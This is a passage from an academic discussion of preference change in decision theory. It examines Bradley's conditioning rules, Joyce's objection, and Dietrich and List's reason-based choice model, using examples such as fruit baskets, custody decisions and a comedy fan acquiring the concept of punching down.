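Bradley's rule can also reproduce the change in salience. We divide the possibilities according to whether care is available to everyone, lower the desirability of available care from 0.8 to −0.2, and raise that of its absence from −0.8 to 0.2. The rule then gives the right desirabilities for everything else. However, we could not predict from the rule alone what she would want if other people's care became salient again. Dietrich and List's model implies that other people's care would regain its old weight of 2. Bradley's rule allows any weight, so it covers changes that their model excludes but makes fewer predictions.

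It can describe someone like Alice, the house buyer who puts quality first after a windfall, even if we suppose that only her priorities change and not her circumstances. But we have to supply the new desirabilities. If we know only that our agent has come to prefer cheap care for herself to expensive care for everyone, the weight of cheap care could be anything above 2. At 2.5 she would still want the reform to pass, since its passing would have a desirability of 2.35 and its failing 2.15. She would want it to fail only if the weight were above 3.

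Sven Ove Hansson handles incomplete input differently. In his model, the agent adopts the ranking that includes the new preference and otherwise differs as little as possible from the old one. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) compares the two approaches and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic. He also argues that it neglects an important mechanism of change and disregards relevant endogenous information (information internal to the agent's state of mind). The reform example supports at least the complaint that Bradley's rule demands a lot of input, since people may notice that they have come to prefer one thing to another without being able to say by how much.

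### When conditional desirabilities stay fixed

Bradley also derives the rule from a condition on preferences. Suppose the agent's preferences before and after the change satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms and have no upper or lower limit of desirability. If she ranks propositions the same way as before, supposing any given member of the partition is true, then generalised conditioning represents the change in her attitudes. Our agent's desirabilities do have limits, so we have to assume that her conditional desirabilities stay fixed, not just her rankings.

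It seems reasonable that your confidence that there will be fish should not affect which wine you prefer supposing there is. Bradley thinks this argument works for how the value of one proposition depends on the truth of another. But a change in the probability of a proposition can also be evidence about what would happen if it were true. If you learn that someone will take the bus, you may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so worry less that he will be late if he takes it. Bradley suggests that, if such counterexamples are genuine, his theorem describes where the rule applies but does not show that everyone should follow it.

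Changes in desire can violate the assumption too. Money troubles might make our agent value cheap care more and care less about other people. If the weight of care for everyone fell from 2 to 0, the conditional desirability of care for everyone given cheap care would fall as well. We would then get the wrong answer using the partition into cheap and expensive care, but the right one using the partition into all four combinations.

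Bradley can say that the first partition did not capture the whole effect of what happened to her. This is true, but we could say it whenever the rule failed, just as defenders of Dietrich and List's Axiom 2 can always add another salient property. The rule makes a testable prediction only if we choose the partition before we know how all her desires have changed. (When she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered, she may need a new partition altogether.)

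### Joyce's objection to conditional desirability

Joyce rejects Bradley's definition of conditional desirability. In a 1999 book, Joyce equated the desirability of X given A with V(X and A), as Jeffrey and Jordan Howard Sobel had done, so that supposing A leaves the value of A in place. Bradley's definition cancels that value, because V(A | A) = V(T). Joyce renewed the criticism in *Conditional desirability* (2021), his comments on Bradley's book, and Bradley responded to this and other challenges in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022).

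The two definitions agree about which of two propositions is more desirable given A, because they differ only by the constant V(T) − V(A). Bradley accepts that the agent's conditional preferences can't settle which definition is right, but he offers a rough betting argument for his own. Suppose you would pay 60 for a sunny picnic, but only 30 for sun and, given that it will be sunny, 20 for a picnic. A trader could sell you the sunny picnic for 60 and buy the two parts back for 50. (Bradley describes the trades the other way round, but then the trader would lose money.) This doesn't refute Joyce, because if V(X | A) means the value of the whole package, it isn't meant to be the price of the second part.

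Bradley's better arguments concern the purpose of conditional desirability. If desirability measures how welcome news would be, A is no news to someone who already supposes A. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Orri Stefánsson show that Jeffrey's theory treats certainty in the same way. As a proposition becomes more probable, its desirability approaches that of the tautology. They trace the idea to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that we desire only what we do not already have.

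Wolfgang Spohn and Bolker pointed out to Jeffrey that this might seem to make it impossible to act on a firm decision. If you decide to do something because it is desirable, and are then certain that you will do it, you become indifferent between doing it and the tautology. Bradley replies that you have the desire before deliberation and the indifference after it. As you become more confident that you will act, acting and not acting lose the same amount of desirability, so the difference between them remains.

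Bradley also wants to define independence. A natural definition is that X is independent of Y if supposing Y makes no difference to how desirable X is. On Bradley's definition of conditional desirability, this relation is symmetric and only the tautology is independent of itself, whereas on Joyce's, every proposition is independent of itself, because "A and A" is equivalent to A.

The third argument bears directly on the rule. Someone who decides to get fit may come to like the idea of a long walk to work, but still care as much as before about phoning her mother on the way. Bradley's definition allows for this. On Joyce's definition, the desirability of the phone call given the walk is the desirability of the two together, which has gone up. If we held all conditional desirabilities in Joyce's sense fixed, the desirability of the walk itself could not change, since it is the desirability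 of the tautology given the walk.

However, the rule does not depend on which definition we choose. We can instead hold V(T) constant and require that the differences between desirabilities given each Aᵢ stay fixed. Both definitions give the same differences, so Joyce could accept the rule in this form.

Someone might also want to keep Joyce's quantity. A patient who knows that her operation has succeeded no longer hopes for success, but she can still think about how much better it is than failure. Bradley can represent this comparison with the patient's unconditional desirabilities from before she knew the outcome. But V(X and A) more directly measures how good things are on a supposition, rather than how much further news would add.

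### Can a basic desire depend on information?

The model with fixed fundamental desires looks very much like the view that Bradley rejects, on which intrinsic desires and information mechanically produce preferences. Part of his answer is that his formulas do not replace judgement. For example, suppose friends invite you to the seaside. You would like to go, but they are keen sailors and you would rather stay at home than sail. Then you hear on the radio that the waves are too high for boats. The trip now looks attractive, until you realise that your friends have probably heard the same news and may not go. Being at the seaside alone would be the worst outcome for you, so you stay at home.

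Bradley represents the first step by Adams conditioning and the second by Jeffrey conditioning. Your basic desires stay the same in both. But he doubts that any general rule could tell you how much the news should lower your confidence that your friends will go. The formulas are for working out the consequences of your judgements once you have made them. Bradley also takes preferences to be judgements, so an agent can reconsider a preference in the light of reasons and doesn't have to treat it as a fact about herself. Thoma (2021) remarks that few decision theorists have defended this common interpretation of preferences as explicitly or in as much detail.

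The other part of the answer is harder to reconcile with talk of fundamental desires. In the finished 2017 version of his book, Bradley doubts that anyone has what the economist Ken Binmore calls intrinsic preferences, those that nothing we could learn would change. We may want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy us enough to try to kill us. He thinks even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

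These examples show less than they seem to, because a desire can change without any change in how you rank more specific alternatives. Being wealthy leaves open whether anyone will murder you for your money, so its desirability depends on how likely that is. If you learned that wealth is dangerous, you could stop wanting it but still rank being wealthy and safe above being poor and safe, and both above being murdered.

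Information sometimes changes that ranking, as it did for the man who lost interest in company after his friend's death. But a preference can be fundamental even if information can change it, so Bradley can deny that anyone has intrinsic preferences in Binmore's sense and still use fundamental desires in his models.

A more radical reading of Bradley's remark is that every preference rests on further preferences and beliefs. If so, the chain of supporting preferences must either go on forever or return to its starting point. A finite mind could not hold an infinite chain. A circle is possible, but it is odd to justify preferring philosophy to finance by a preference for thought over money, and then to justify preferring thought to money by the preference for philosophy over finance. People usually stop at some point and say they just like one thing more.

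We can use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory without deciding whether they are right to stop. Even if no desire is fundamental, a change can begin with a desire rather than a belief. Bradley calls such changes desire-driven. In the reform example, we need to know that cheap care has become more desirable and that the relevant conditional desirabilities have stayed the same. We can then work out the agent's new attitude to the reform, whether or not her desire for cheap care depends on something else.

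## How context changes what is salient, and what choices reveal

When the agent in the health-care example stopped responding to other people's care, we simply removed that property from her motivational state. To predict such a change, we need to know which properties are salient in which context. The motivation function specifies this by assigning a motivational state to every context. In their game-theory paper, Dietrich and List say that a context can be any situation we can observe the agent to be in, such as a particular menu, a way of wording a question, a social role or the months after an attack of gallstones.

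### Options and contexts

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List use the motivation function to explain choices. An option is something the agent can choose, such as a piece of fruit, described without reference to the situation. A context makes certain options available, and it may have other features too, such as background music or the agent's being drunk. Properties now belong to an option in a context, and there are three kinds:

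- An option property depends only on the option. A yoghurt is low-fat wherever it is on sale.
- A context property depends only on the context, for instance whether the shop stocks premium brands.
- A relational property depends on both. A yoghurt may be the cheapest on display in one shop and not in another.

Let P(x, K) be the set of all the listed properties that option x has in context K, and let M(K) be the set of properties that are salient in K. The agent perceives x as

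x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

the salient properties that x has in that context. She chooses an option if its set of salient properties ranks at least as high as that of every other available option. If several options tie at the top, she is willing to take any of them. The weighing relation is the same in every context.

Dietrich and List add the constraint that M(K) can differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some context property. If we think a shopper became more concerned about her diet between two visits to the same shop, we have to point to something that changed, such as a new poster about heart disease.

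### Two kinds of context-dependence

A context can affect a choice by changing which properties the agent cares about. Dietrich and List call this context-variance. She may also care about the context itself, or about how the options relate to it, which they call context-relatedness.

They illustrate both with four dinner guests choosing from a fruit basket, adapting an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit counts as polite to take if it isn't the last of its kind. All four guests rank larger fruit above smaller fruit when size is salient. Pauline and William also rank any polite choice above any impolite one when politeness is salient. The first basket below contains two small apples and one big banana, and the second also contains a small chocolate-covered pear.

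| Guest | Salient without chocolate | Salient with chocolate | Takes from the first basket | Takes from the second basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Size and politeness | Size and politeness | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | Nothing | Size | Anything | Banana |
| William | Size and politeness | Size | An apple | Banana |

Coco and William change what they care about when they smell chocolate. Pauline always cares about the same things, but her choices can still reverse. If the host adds a small banana to the first basket, the big banana is no longer the last of its kind, so she takes the big banana instead of an apple. No ranking of the fruits themselves could produce both choices.

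Framing effects can be cases of context-variance. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a biscuit and a dessert that is 20% fat. The dessert's label reads either "80% fat-free" or "20% fat". These count as different properties in the model, although they apply to the same foods. If she ranks {80% fat-free} above ∅ and ∅ above {20% fat}, and only the property on the label is salient, she chooses the dessert under the first label and the biscuit under the second.

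Schwarz has some doubts about this treatment of framing, because if we distinguish properties this finely, an outcome may no longer determine a list of properties, even when we know which ones are selected. This doesn't seem to be a problem in the shopper's case, since the dessert is both 80% fat-free and 20% fat under either label, and the label affects only which property is salient. Schwarz is more convincing when he says that we don't need variable salience to explain why choices depend on the menu, since Pauline's choices depend on it even though her motivational state is constant.

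Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often goes with bounded rationality and context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour. For example, a professor might vote for a university reform if the dean has followed the proper procedures, and against it otherwise, although the reform would have the same effects either way. Her motivation is context-related because she cares about how the vote came about, which is a property of the context. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the match is only rough. A doctor who ignores her patients' wealth at work but considers it when raising money for the hospital has context-variant motivation, yet she seems entirely reasonable.

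### Choosing cars in a circle

The motivation function can also make the car buyer's hidden cycle visible in behaviour. Suppose the salient properties are always exactly those that some of the cars on offer have and others lack.

| Cars on offer | Salient properties | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummer and Beetle | Big, environmentally friendly | {B} > {E} | Hummer |
| Beetle and Hybrid | Fast, big | {F} > {B} | Beetle |
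| Hybrid and Hummer | Fast, environmentally friendly | {E} > {F} | Hybrid |

If she owns the Beetle, she will pay a little to exchange it for the Hummer, then a little more to exchange the Hummer for the Hybrid, and more again to get the Beetle back.

With all three cars on offer, all three properties are salient, and she is willing to take any of the cars. No preference relation over the cars can account for her choices. If she is willing to take the Beetle from all three, she must weakly prefer it to the Hummer, so she should also be willing to take it when only those two are available.

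The circle here depends on both the rule for salience and her weighing relation being cyclic. For a buyer with additive weights, ignoring a property that both cars share lowers both totals equally, so each choice agrees with her ranking of the cars when everything is salient. But other rules for salience can make such a buyer choose in a circle too, so circular choices don't prove that someone's weighing relation is cyclic. Suppose her weights are 3 for speed, 2 for size and 1 for environmental friendliness, so that the Hummer scores 5, the Beetle 4 and the Hybrid 3. If everything is salient in the first two choices, she takes the Hummer over the Beetle and the Beetle over the Hybrid. If an advertisement then makes only environmental friendliness salient, she takes the Hybrid over the Hummer.

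### What the model requires of choices

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices have a reason-based explanation, relative to a given list of properties, if and only if those choices meet two conditions. Both conditions concern an option's full combination of listed properties, whether or not those properties are salient.

*Condition 1.* If two available options have the same combination of properties, the agent is willing to take both or neither.

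*Condition 2.* Suppose combination A is available in context K. If, for each combination B available in K, the agent has chosen A in some context where B was also available, then she chooses A in K.

Condition 2 adapts a condition that the economist Marcel Richter used in 1971 to characterise choices that fit a preference relation. Richter's version concerns options rather than combinations of properties. It rules out the choices of someone who takes the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes only the banana when there is no coconut. She chose the apple in the first case when the banana was available, so she should also be willing to take it in the second.

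Whether Condition 2 excludes her depends on which properties we list. If the list contains only the properties of being an apple, a banana and a coconut, the apple has the same combination of properties in both cases and she violates the condition. If we add the context property that a coconut is on offer, the apple has a different combination in each case, and her choices no longer conflict. In general, neither condition connects choices in two contexts that differ in any listed context property.

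### Can the model explain anything?

The longer the list of context properties, the fewer patterns of choice the model rules out. At the extreme, the list has a separate property for every option in every context, such as "being the apple in a basket with a coconut". Each property then applies in only one context, so any pattern of choices has a reason-based explanation. But that explanation would be empty, since it would amount to saying that the agent took the apple from that basket because she preferred to.

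Dietrich and List reply that standard choice theory has the same weakness. If we treat an apple with a coconut nearby and an apple without one as different options, a preference relation can rationalise any choices. Broome made a similar point about the drinker with circular preferences. Standard theory rules out some choices only because economists assume in advance, usually without saying so, which differences create a new option. Other sciences also test their theories together with such auxiliary hypotheses. When Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier postulated another planet, Vulcan, instead of giving up the theory.

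This shows that the reason-based model is no worse off in principle. But it has more places to make adjustments, and an economist who has fixed the options has fewer decisions left to make than one who must also choose the properties and decide when they are salient. So it matters whether we can pin the model down before seeing the choices. In the game-theory paper, Dietrich and List list three hypotheses that together do this:

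- which motivational states are possible for the agent;
- which motivational state each context produces;
- what the agent's weighing relation is.

Together, the three imply a preference order for every context and so, on the usual assumptions, what the agent will choose. But even one of them can make the model testable. If we assume only that at most three properties are salient at once, then each option either has or lacks each of the three, so there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations. By Axiom 1, options with the same combination tie, so the agent's preference order can have at most eight levels. If someone strictly ranks nine yoghurts in a single context, the hypothesis is false.

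This prediction is stricter than it looks, because properties in the model are yes-or-no. A shopper who cares only about price will rank all nine yoghurts if they have nine different prices. The hypothesis excludes her, although we would naturally say she is responding to one thing. If each price counts as a separate property, three salient properties allow only four levels, one for each of the three prices and one for all the others. A limit on attention is therefore plausible only if price counts as a single consideration, and then the limit of eight no longer follows.

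If every context produces the same motivational state, and only option properties are salient, the agent must have the same preference order in all of them, as in standard theory. If the weighing relation is separable and her motivational state is stable, adding the same properties to two options cannot change which one she prefers.

### Predicting choices in new contexts

Standard choice theory is little help in predicting choices among options that the agent has never encountered. For example, we can't infer what someone thinks of plums from how they rank apples and bananas. A reason-based explanation can help more with such predictions, because the same properties recur in new combinations of options. Dietrich and List define three ways to extend an explanation of observed choices, each applying to more contexts than the one before.

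| Prediction | New contexts it covers | When it is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Those offering the same full combinations of properties as an observed context | The agent's choices in all contexts have some reason-based explanation |
| Semi-courageous | Those with the same context properties as an observed context, and with options that the agent perceives in the same ways as the options in some observed context | The explanation of the observed choices extends to the new contexts |
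| Courageous | As above, but only the context properties that affect salience need to match | The explanation extends, and no further context property affects salience |

Suppose we have seen Bonnie take the big banana from a basket that also held two small apples. A basket with two small plums and one big orange offers the same combinations of size and politeness, so the cautious prediction is that she will take the orange. If there is only one plum, taking the plum is no longer polite, so the combinations have changed and the cautious method gives no prediction. But if only size is salient for Bonnie, she perceives the fruits as before, and the semi-courageous prediction is still the orange.

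The courageous method can mispredict William's choices. Suppose we have watched him only at dinners without chocolate, including one where he was offered two small apples, a big banana and a small ordinary pear, and politely took an apple. Nothing we have seen suggests that chocolate affects what is salient for him. If the host replaces the pear with a chocolate-covered one, the method predicts that he will take an apple again, but he takes the banana.

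Dietrich and List's remedy is to observe a large and representative range of contexts. This is sensible, but we can't tell from the theorem when the range is wide enough. To know that we should test William with chocolate rather than a different tablecloth, we need some prior idea of what affects people's attention.

### Awarding and denying custody

The psychologists Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed in *Reason-based choice* that people facing a difficult decision look for reasons that would resolve the conflict and justify their choice. In their best-known example, participants read about two parents in a custody dispute. One was unremarkable in every respect. The other had clear advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of travel for work. Most participants asked which parent should get custody chose the second, but so did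 most of those asked which parent should be denied custody.

In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir (1993) studied the pattern more generally, using pairs in which an "enriched" option had more good features and more bad features than an "impoverished" one. He explained the pattern by compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to advantages when choosing and to disadvantages when rejecting.

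Dietrich and List's model can reproduce this with a constant weighing relation. Suppose the enriched parent's close relationship has a weight of 3 and their travel has a weight of −3, while the other parent has neither property. If only advantages are salient when people award custody, the enriched parent scores 3 against 0 and gets custody. If only disadvantages are salient when they deny it, the same parent scores −3 against 0 and is denied it.

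On Shafir's explanation, however, the question changes how much the features count, not whether they count. Suppose both features are always salient, but advantages count double in awarding and disadvantages count double in denying. The scores are then 6 − 3 = 3 for awarding and 3 − 6 = −3 for denying, and the choices are the same. We could separate the two accounts by giving the enriched parent a further drawback. If drawbacks are not salient when people award custody, this should make no difference to the award, whereas on Shafir's account it should make the parent less likely to win. Dietrich and List's model can also represent Shafir's account, but only by treating the question itself, whether to award or deny custody, as a salient property. The fixed weighing relation would then rank the parents' features differently in combination with each question.

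Another rival is the accentuation hypothesis, according to which people exaggerate the difference between two options more when they choose than when they reject. The option that is better overall should then do better in choosing than in rejecting, whether or not it is the enriched one. An enriched option that is worse overall should therefore do worse in choosing than in rejecting, whereas the compatibility hypothesis predicts that it should do better.

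The effect is also in dispute. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) ran a very close replication of Shafir's problems and did not find the pattern consistently. A published reply, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, argues that such replications can be highly misleading when the meaning or appeal of the materials has since changed. This is a fair concern about the custody problem, because attitudes to working parents have changed since 1993. But it could explain away almost any failed replication unless the researchers also measure how attractive today's participants find each feature. Until they do, the custody problem is more useful as an illustration of how salience might work than as evidence that it works that way.

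### Joint and separate evaluation

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had many more entries but a torn cover, and the other looked like new. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the like-new dictionary offered more.

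The number of entries plausibly becomes salient when people see the dictionaries side by side. When they see a single dictionary, only the condition of its cover is salient, so the one that looks like new does better. A constant weighing relation then explains both results if the number of entries outweighs condition.

Hsee instead argues that most people don't know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so they can't tell whether a given number is good until they have something to compare it with. On this view, someone who sees one dictionary may pay full attention to the number without knowing whether it is good. The comparison gives her information, and her fundamental preferences need not have changed. Bradley could describe the case with his first model, in which the agent only learns something.

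Another possibility is that people care about having the larger of the dictionaries on offer. This would be context-relatedness, with the same properties salient in every context.

To separate attention from information, we could ask people who see only one dictionary to copy down its number of entries. This would draw their attention to the number without helping them to interpret it. If that alone raised offers for the larger dictionary, it would support the salience explanation. Telling people how many entries dictionaries typically have would be a weaker test. If Hsee is right, this should raise offers for the larger dictionary, but it might also do so merely by drawing attention to size.

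Information may also explain framing effects. A shopper may reasonably suspect that a producer who writes "80% fat-free" is selling something leaner than similar products. If so, the label changes her beliefs, and she might respond to it the same way even if both "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" were always salient to her.

### Different reasons for the same choices

Even if we set changes in belief aside, an agent's choices may fit several reason-based explanations. Context-variance seems to explain the choices of Coco, who takes any fruit unless there is chocolate about, but Dietrich and List show that we can also explain them without it. In this second explanation, size and the presence of chocolate are always salient for him, and his weighing relation ranks all combinations without chocolate equally and those with chocolate by size. He then makes the same choices, though what he cares about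 never changes.

They prove that for any reason-based explanation, there is another that yields the same choices with a constant motivational state. To construct it, we add the relevant context properties to that state and use the weighing relation, instead of the motivation function, to account for how choices vary with the context. So we can never tell from choices alone that someone's motivation varies with the context, unless we restrict which properties may be salient, for example by excluding properties of the context.

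In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2014), an earlier version of the paper, the difficulty arises from the options instead. A voter supports experienced candidates in one election and young ones in another. The experienced candidates happen to be exactly those who are not young, so in the first election he may have liked their experience or been put off by the others' youth. A similar election between an experienced 60-year-old and a 45-year-old who entered politics at 22 could help show which. A voter who responds only to experience would be indifferent between them, but one who is put off by youth would prefer the older candidate.

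Moral theories raise the same problem. In *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by two things: which properties matter in each context, and how they matter. Together these determine which options are permissible, but different combinations of the two can yield the same verdicts. For example, one theory might hold that lying ceases to matter when a life is at stake. Another might hold that lying and danger to life always matter, but that lying makes an option no worse when combined with such danger. The two theories permit the same actions in every case but differ in their explanations of why a particular lie is permissible.

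Dietrich and List suggest three ways to choose between explanations of an agent's choices. We can prefer explanations in which every salient property makes an observable difference to what the agent does. We can also look for a simple explanation, with few salient properties that seldom change from one context to another. These two aims may conflict. In Coco's case, we can have fewer salient properties or a constant set of them, but not both. Finally, we can use evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond when they learn about a property. Dietrich and List suspect that people know more about which properties they are responding to than about what made those properties salient.

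### Behaviourism and mentalism

Many economists would object that the two explanations of Coco's behaviour do not really differ. A behaviourist takes preferences to be mere summaries of choices, and can treat a weighing relation and a motivation function as summaries too. On this view, if both explanations yield the same choices, they are two notations for the same facts, and we should use whichever is easier to work with.

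Dietrich and List reject this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). They argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like the unobservable entities in other sciences. Physicists infer that electrons exist from what they observe, but they don't treat electrons as summaries of those observations. Similarly, choices are evidence about what an agent wants, and there is no good scientific reason to exclude other evidence.

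They also argue in the paper on choice that psychological accuracy matters for prediction, because an explanation that fits the observed choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in a new context. Suppose that, at dinners without chocolate, we have seen Coco choose only among small and medium fruits. If nothing is salient for him at such dinners, he will perceive a big fruit just like any other, and the semi-courageous prediction is that he will still take anything. If size is always salient, he will perceive a big fruit at such a dinner as a new kind of option, and the same method gives no prediction.

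This argument should persuade a behaviourist to care about which explanation is better, but not to become a mentalist. What Coco would choose from a new basket is still a fact about his behaviour, so a behaviourist can prefer the explanation that predicts it and still regard preferences as summaries of choices, though these must now include possible choices as well as actual ones.

Behaviourists and mentalists disagree more sharply about explanations that yield the same choices in every possible context, as Coco's two explanations do when fully specified. The behaviourist thinks there is nothing left to discover, while the mentalist thinks there is still a fact about whether size is salient to Coco when there is no chocolate, and that something other than his choices might be evidence of it. For example, we could ask him after dinner which fruit was the biggest. If he has no idea, that is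 some evidence that size wasn't salient. A correct answer would prove little, because people often notice things that don't affect what they want. The behaviourist may reply that answering a question is behaviour too, but then he has accepted evidence other than choices between options.

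## What happens to preferences when an agent acquires a concept

Coco could have noticed which fruit was the biggest, even if he didn't, but a property can't be salient for a person who has no concept of it. A comedy fan might know the target of every joke in her favourite routines, and know that some of the targets are much worse off than the comedian. If she then acquires the concept of punching down, which means making fun of people worse off than yourself, some of those routines may put her off, although she has learned no new fact about them.

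In Dietrich and List's model, when an agent acquires a concept, her motivational state gains a new property while her weighing relation stays the same. Whether this is a good explanation of the change in her preferences depends partly on how a property becomes salient. Dietrich and List sketch three accounts of this but don't commit to any of them.

### Conceiving, understanding and attending

On the simplest account, a property becomes salient as soon as the agent can conceive of it, meaning that she distinguishes the alternatives that have it from those that don't. Most people don't distinguish worlds with an even number of grains of sand from worlds with an odd number, so evenness can't affect what they choose. Dietrich and List think that an agent must be able to conceive of a property for it to motivate her, but that this is perhaps not sufficient. For example, someone who reads about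 the grains of sand can then draw the distinction but probably still doesn't care about it.

On another account, the agent must also understand what the property is like. The policy maker who favours an invasion may know which policies lead to war but have no real sense of what a war involves. A survivor's story could give him one. Dietrich and List admit that this account needs a clear distinction between abstract and qualitative understanding, which they leave for others to work out.

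On the last account, a property is salient if the agent attends to it or uses it as a criterion when forming her preferences. She can understand far more properties than she can attend to at once. Attention can also be deliberate, as when someone asks herself which considerations ought to count.

The accounts disagree about whether acquiring a concept is enough to change a preference.

| What makes a property salient | Is acquiring the concept enough? | Can the property stop being salient while she keeps the concept? | Axiom 1 |
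|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving of it | Yes | No | True almost by definition |
| Understanding what it is like | Only if understanding comes with the concept | Perhaps, if the understanding fades | A psychological hypothesis |
| Attending to it | No, but she needs the concept in order to attend | Yes | True almost by definition |

Many of Dietrich and List's own examples don't involve a new concept. In one, a businessman survives a plane crash and afterwards prefers a life devoted to charity to one devoted to making money. He already knew what charity was before the crash. If conceiving of a property were enough to change his preferences, they should have changed years earlier, so understanding or attention must explain the change.

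Axiom 1, on which alternatives with the same salient properties tie, is easy to accept if salience is a matter of conceiving. The agent can't prefer one alternative to another if she doesn't distinguish them. It is almost as easy to accept if salience is a matter of attention, provided that attending to a property includes every way of using it. (A shopper may favour a heavy bottle without ever thinking about its weight.)

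If salience requires understanding, however, Axiom 1 implies that properties the agent doesn't understand from the inside make no difference to her preferences. This looks false as it stands, though Dietrich and List call it an interesting hypothesis. Nobody knows what it is like to be dead, yet nearly everyone strictly prefers the dish that isn't poisonous. One could reply that people are moved by their understanding of what they would lose by dying. But then a property can motivate someone through its connection with other properties she understands, and the policy maker might likewise have been moved by what he already knew about grief and injury.

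### What Axiom 2 predicts

Suppose the fan is choosing among four routines. Two are sharp and two are flat, and one of each kind punches down. At first only sharpness is salient for her, so she prefers both sharp routines to both flat ones. After she acquires the concept of punching down, her order is:

1. sharp, doesn't punch down
2. flat, doesn't punch down
3. flat, punches down
4. sharp, punches down

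She ranks the sharp cruel routine last because she thinks cruelty is worse when it is well delivered.

By Axiom 2, her preference between two routines that both lack the new property must not change. Neither of the first two routines punches down, and she still prefers the sharp one, as the axiom requires. The axiom doesn't constrain her preferences in the other five pairs, including the pair of cruel routines, where her preference has reversed.

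This prediction depends on listing punching down, rather than its opposite, as the new property. If we say instead that the fan has acquired the concept of sparing people who are worse off, the two cruel routines lack the new property. Axiom 2 then rules out a reversal of her preference between them, so no weighing relation fits her preferences. If we list both properties and they become salient together, every routine has one or the other, so Axiom 2 doesn't constrain how her preferences change. The same thing happened with the four cakes when we added "non-sweet" and "unhealthy" to the list.

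With the cakes, we could treat this as a warning to choose the list carefully, but we have no such choice if conceiving of a property is enough to make it salient. Anyone who can conceive of punching down can tell the routines that do it from the routines that don't, and so can also conceive of not punching down. Dietrich and List don't draw this consequence, but it follows from the conditions under which they say this account strictly implies Axiom 1. One condition is that the salient properties are exactly those the agent can define using the groups of alternatives she distinguishes. If she can define a property from some of these groups, she can define its negation from the rest. A new property and its negation therefore always become salient together, so Axiom 2 never applies and places no limit on how preferences can change, even though this is the account that most directly makes acquiring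 a concept a cause of preference change.

*A model of non-informational preference change* describes alternatives as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent. Adding a dimension raises a similar problem, because every alternative then has a position on it.

Axiom 3 does better because its predictions are the same whether we list punching down, its opposite or both. It fixes the agent's preference between two alternatives whenever both have the new property or both lack it, which covers two pairs out of six on each list. But Axiom 3 requires separability, so anyone who wants predictions that don't depend on how we name the new concept has to exclude people like our fan. She thinks sharpness makes a cruel routine worse, which violates separability on all three lists.

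### Concepts that arrive together

The man who turned against McDonald's when Bordeaux became salient to him seems to violate Axiom 2, because neither restaurant served wine. Dietrich and List replied that the sophistication of the food must have become salient too. This reply is quite natural if salience means that he hadn't been paying attention to the difference between sophisticated and plain food before. It is hard to believe if salience means that he had been unable to tell them apart, since he was choosing between those two restaurants.

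The example does show that the axiom is hard to apply to new concepts, because people seldom acquire them one at a time. Someone who takes a wine course learns about vintages, regions, tannin and which wines suit which dishes. Axiom 2 covers only pairs of dinners that have none of the new properties, so we need a full list of those properties before we can predict anything. We could try to draw up the list without relying on the man's preferences, for instance by asking him to describe both restaurants before and after the change. If he mentioned the sophistication of the food only afterwards, the reply would have some support besides the preference it was meant to explain.

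### The informational rival

An economist who prefers to treat tastes as stable could say that the fan learned something after all. Dietrich and List describe the general strategy, which is to define outcomes more finely, so that what was a single alternative becomes an uncertain prospect. The agent has fixed preferences over the finer outcomes, and new information changes only the probabilities of those outcomes.

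For example, suppose the fan is unsure whether a sharp routine will hurt the people it mocks. She values the routine at 4, minus 10 if it hurts anyone, and values a flat, harmless one at 0. If she thinks the chance of hurting anyone is 10%, the sharp routine has an expected value of 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3, so she prefers it. If the concept of punching down leads her to raise that chance to 50%, the expected value falls to 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, and she prefers the flat routine even though her basic desires haven't changed.

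Dietrich and List accept that some changes are like this but raise three objections to treating them all this way.

Bayes's rule can't raise a probability from zero. The agent must therefore have given every relevant outcome some probability all along, and so must have been aware of them all.

An agent who only learns information is dynamically consistent, meaning that she carries out her plans unless she gets news that bears on them. But a man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine will become salient to him there. Standing outside, he ranks having a soft drink in the bar first, going home second and drinking wine third. If his preferences were stable, he could go in and have the soft drink, but he expects his ranking to change, so he goes home.

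Learning rules out possibilities permanently, so it can't explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as she moves from one setting to another. We could describe outcomes so finely that every switch was a response to something new, but the number of outcomes would become enormous.

More precisely, the last objection is that the informational model can't easily explain why the man's preference reverses every time he walks through the door, when he learns nothing he didn't know the previous evening. The model can explain preferences that go back and forth with the evidence. For example, a rumour may turn you against a restaurant and a denial may win you back.

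Dynamic consistency and reversibility are good objections to an informational account of changes in attention, but they apply less to new concepts. The man outside the bar can plan to resist wine because he already knows all about it, whereas nobody can make specific plans to resist a concept she doesn't have. People also rarely lose a concept they have acquired, so there may be no reversal to explain.

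The objection about prior awareness applies to concepts, but it doesn't refute every informational explanation. The fan already knew what it was to hurt someone, so the new concept may have changed her preferences only by prompting her to revise the probability that a routine would do so. In that case, the economist's account is correct. It fails if she objects to punching down as such, even when she is sure that nobody will be hurt. We could test this by asking her about a routine performed in an empty room.

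Dietrich and List add that an agent with fixed preferences over all the finer outcomes would need more beliefs and preferences than is psychologically plausible. One could make a similar objection to their own weighing relation, as discussed below.

### Alternatives as the agent perceives them

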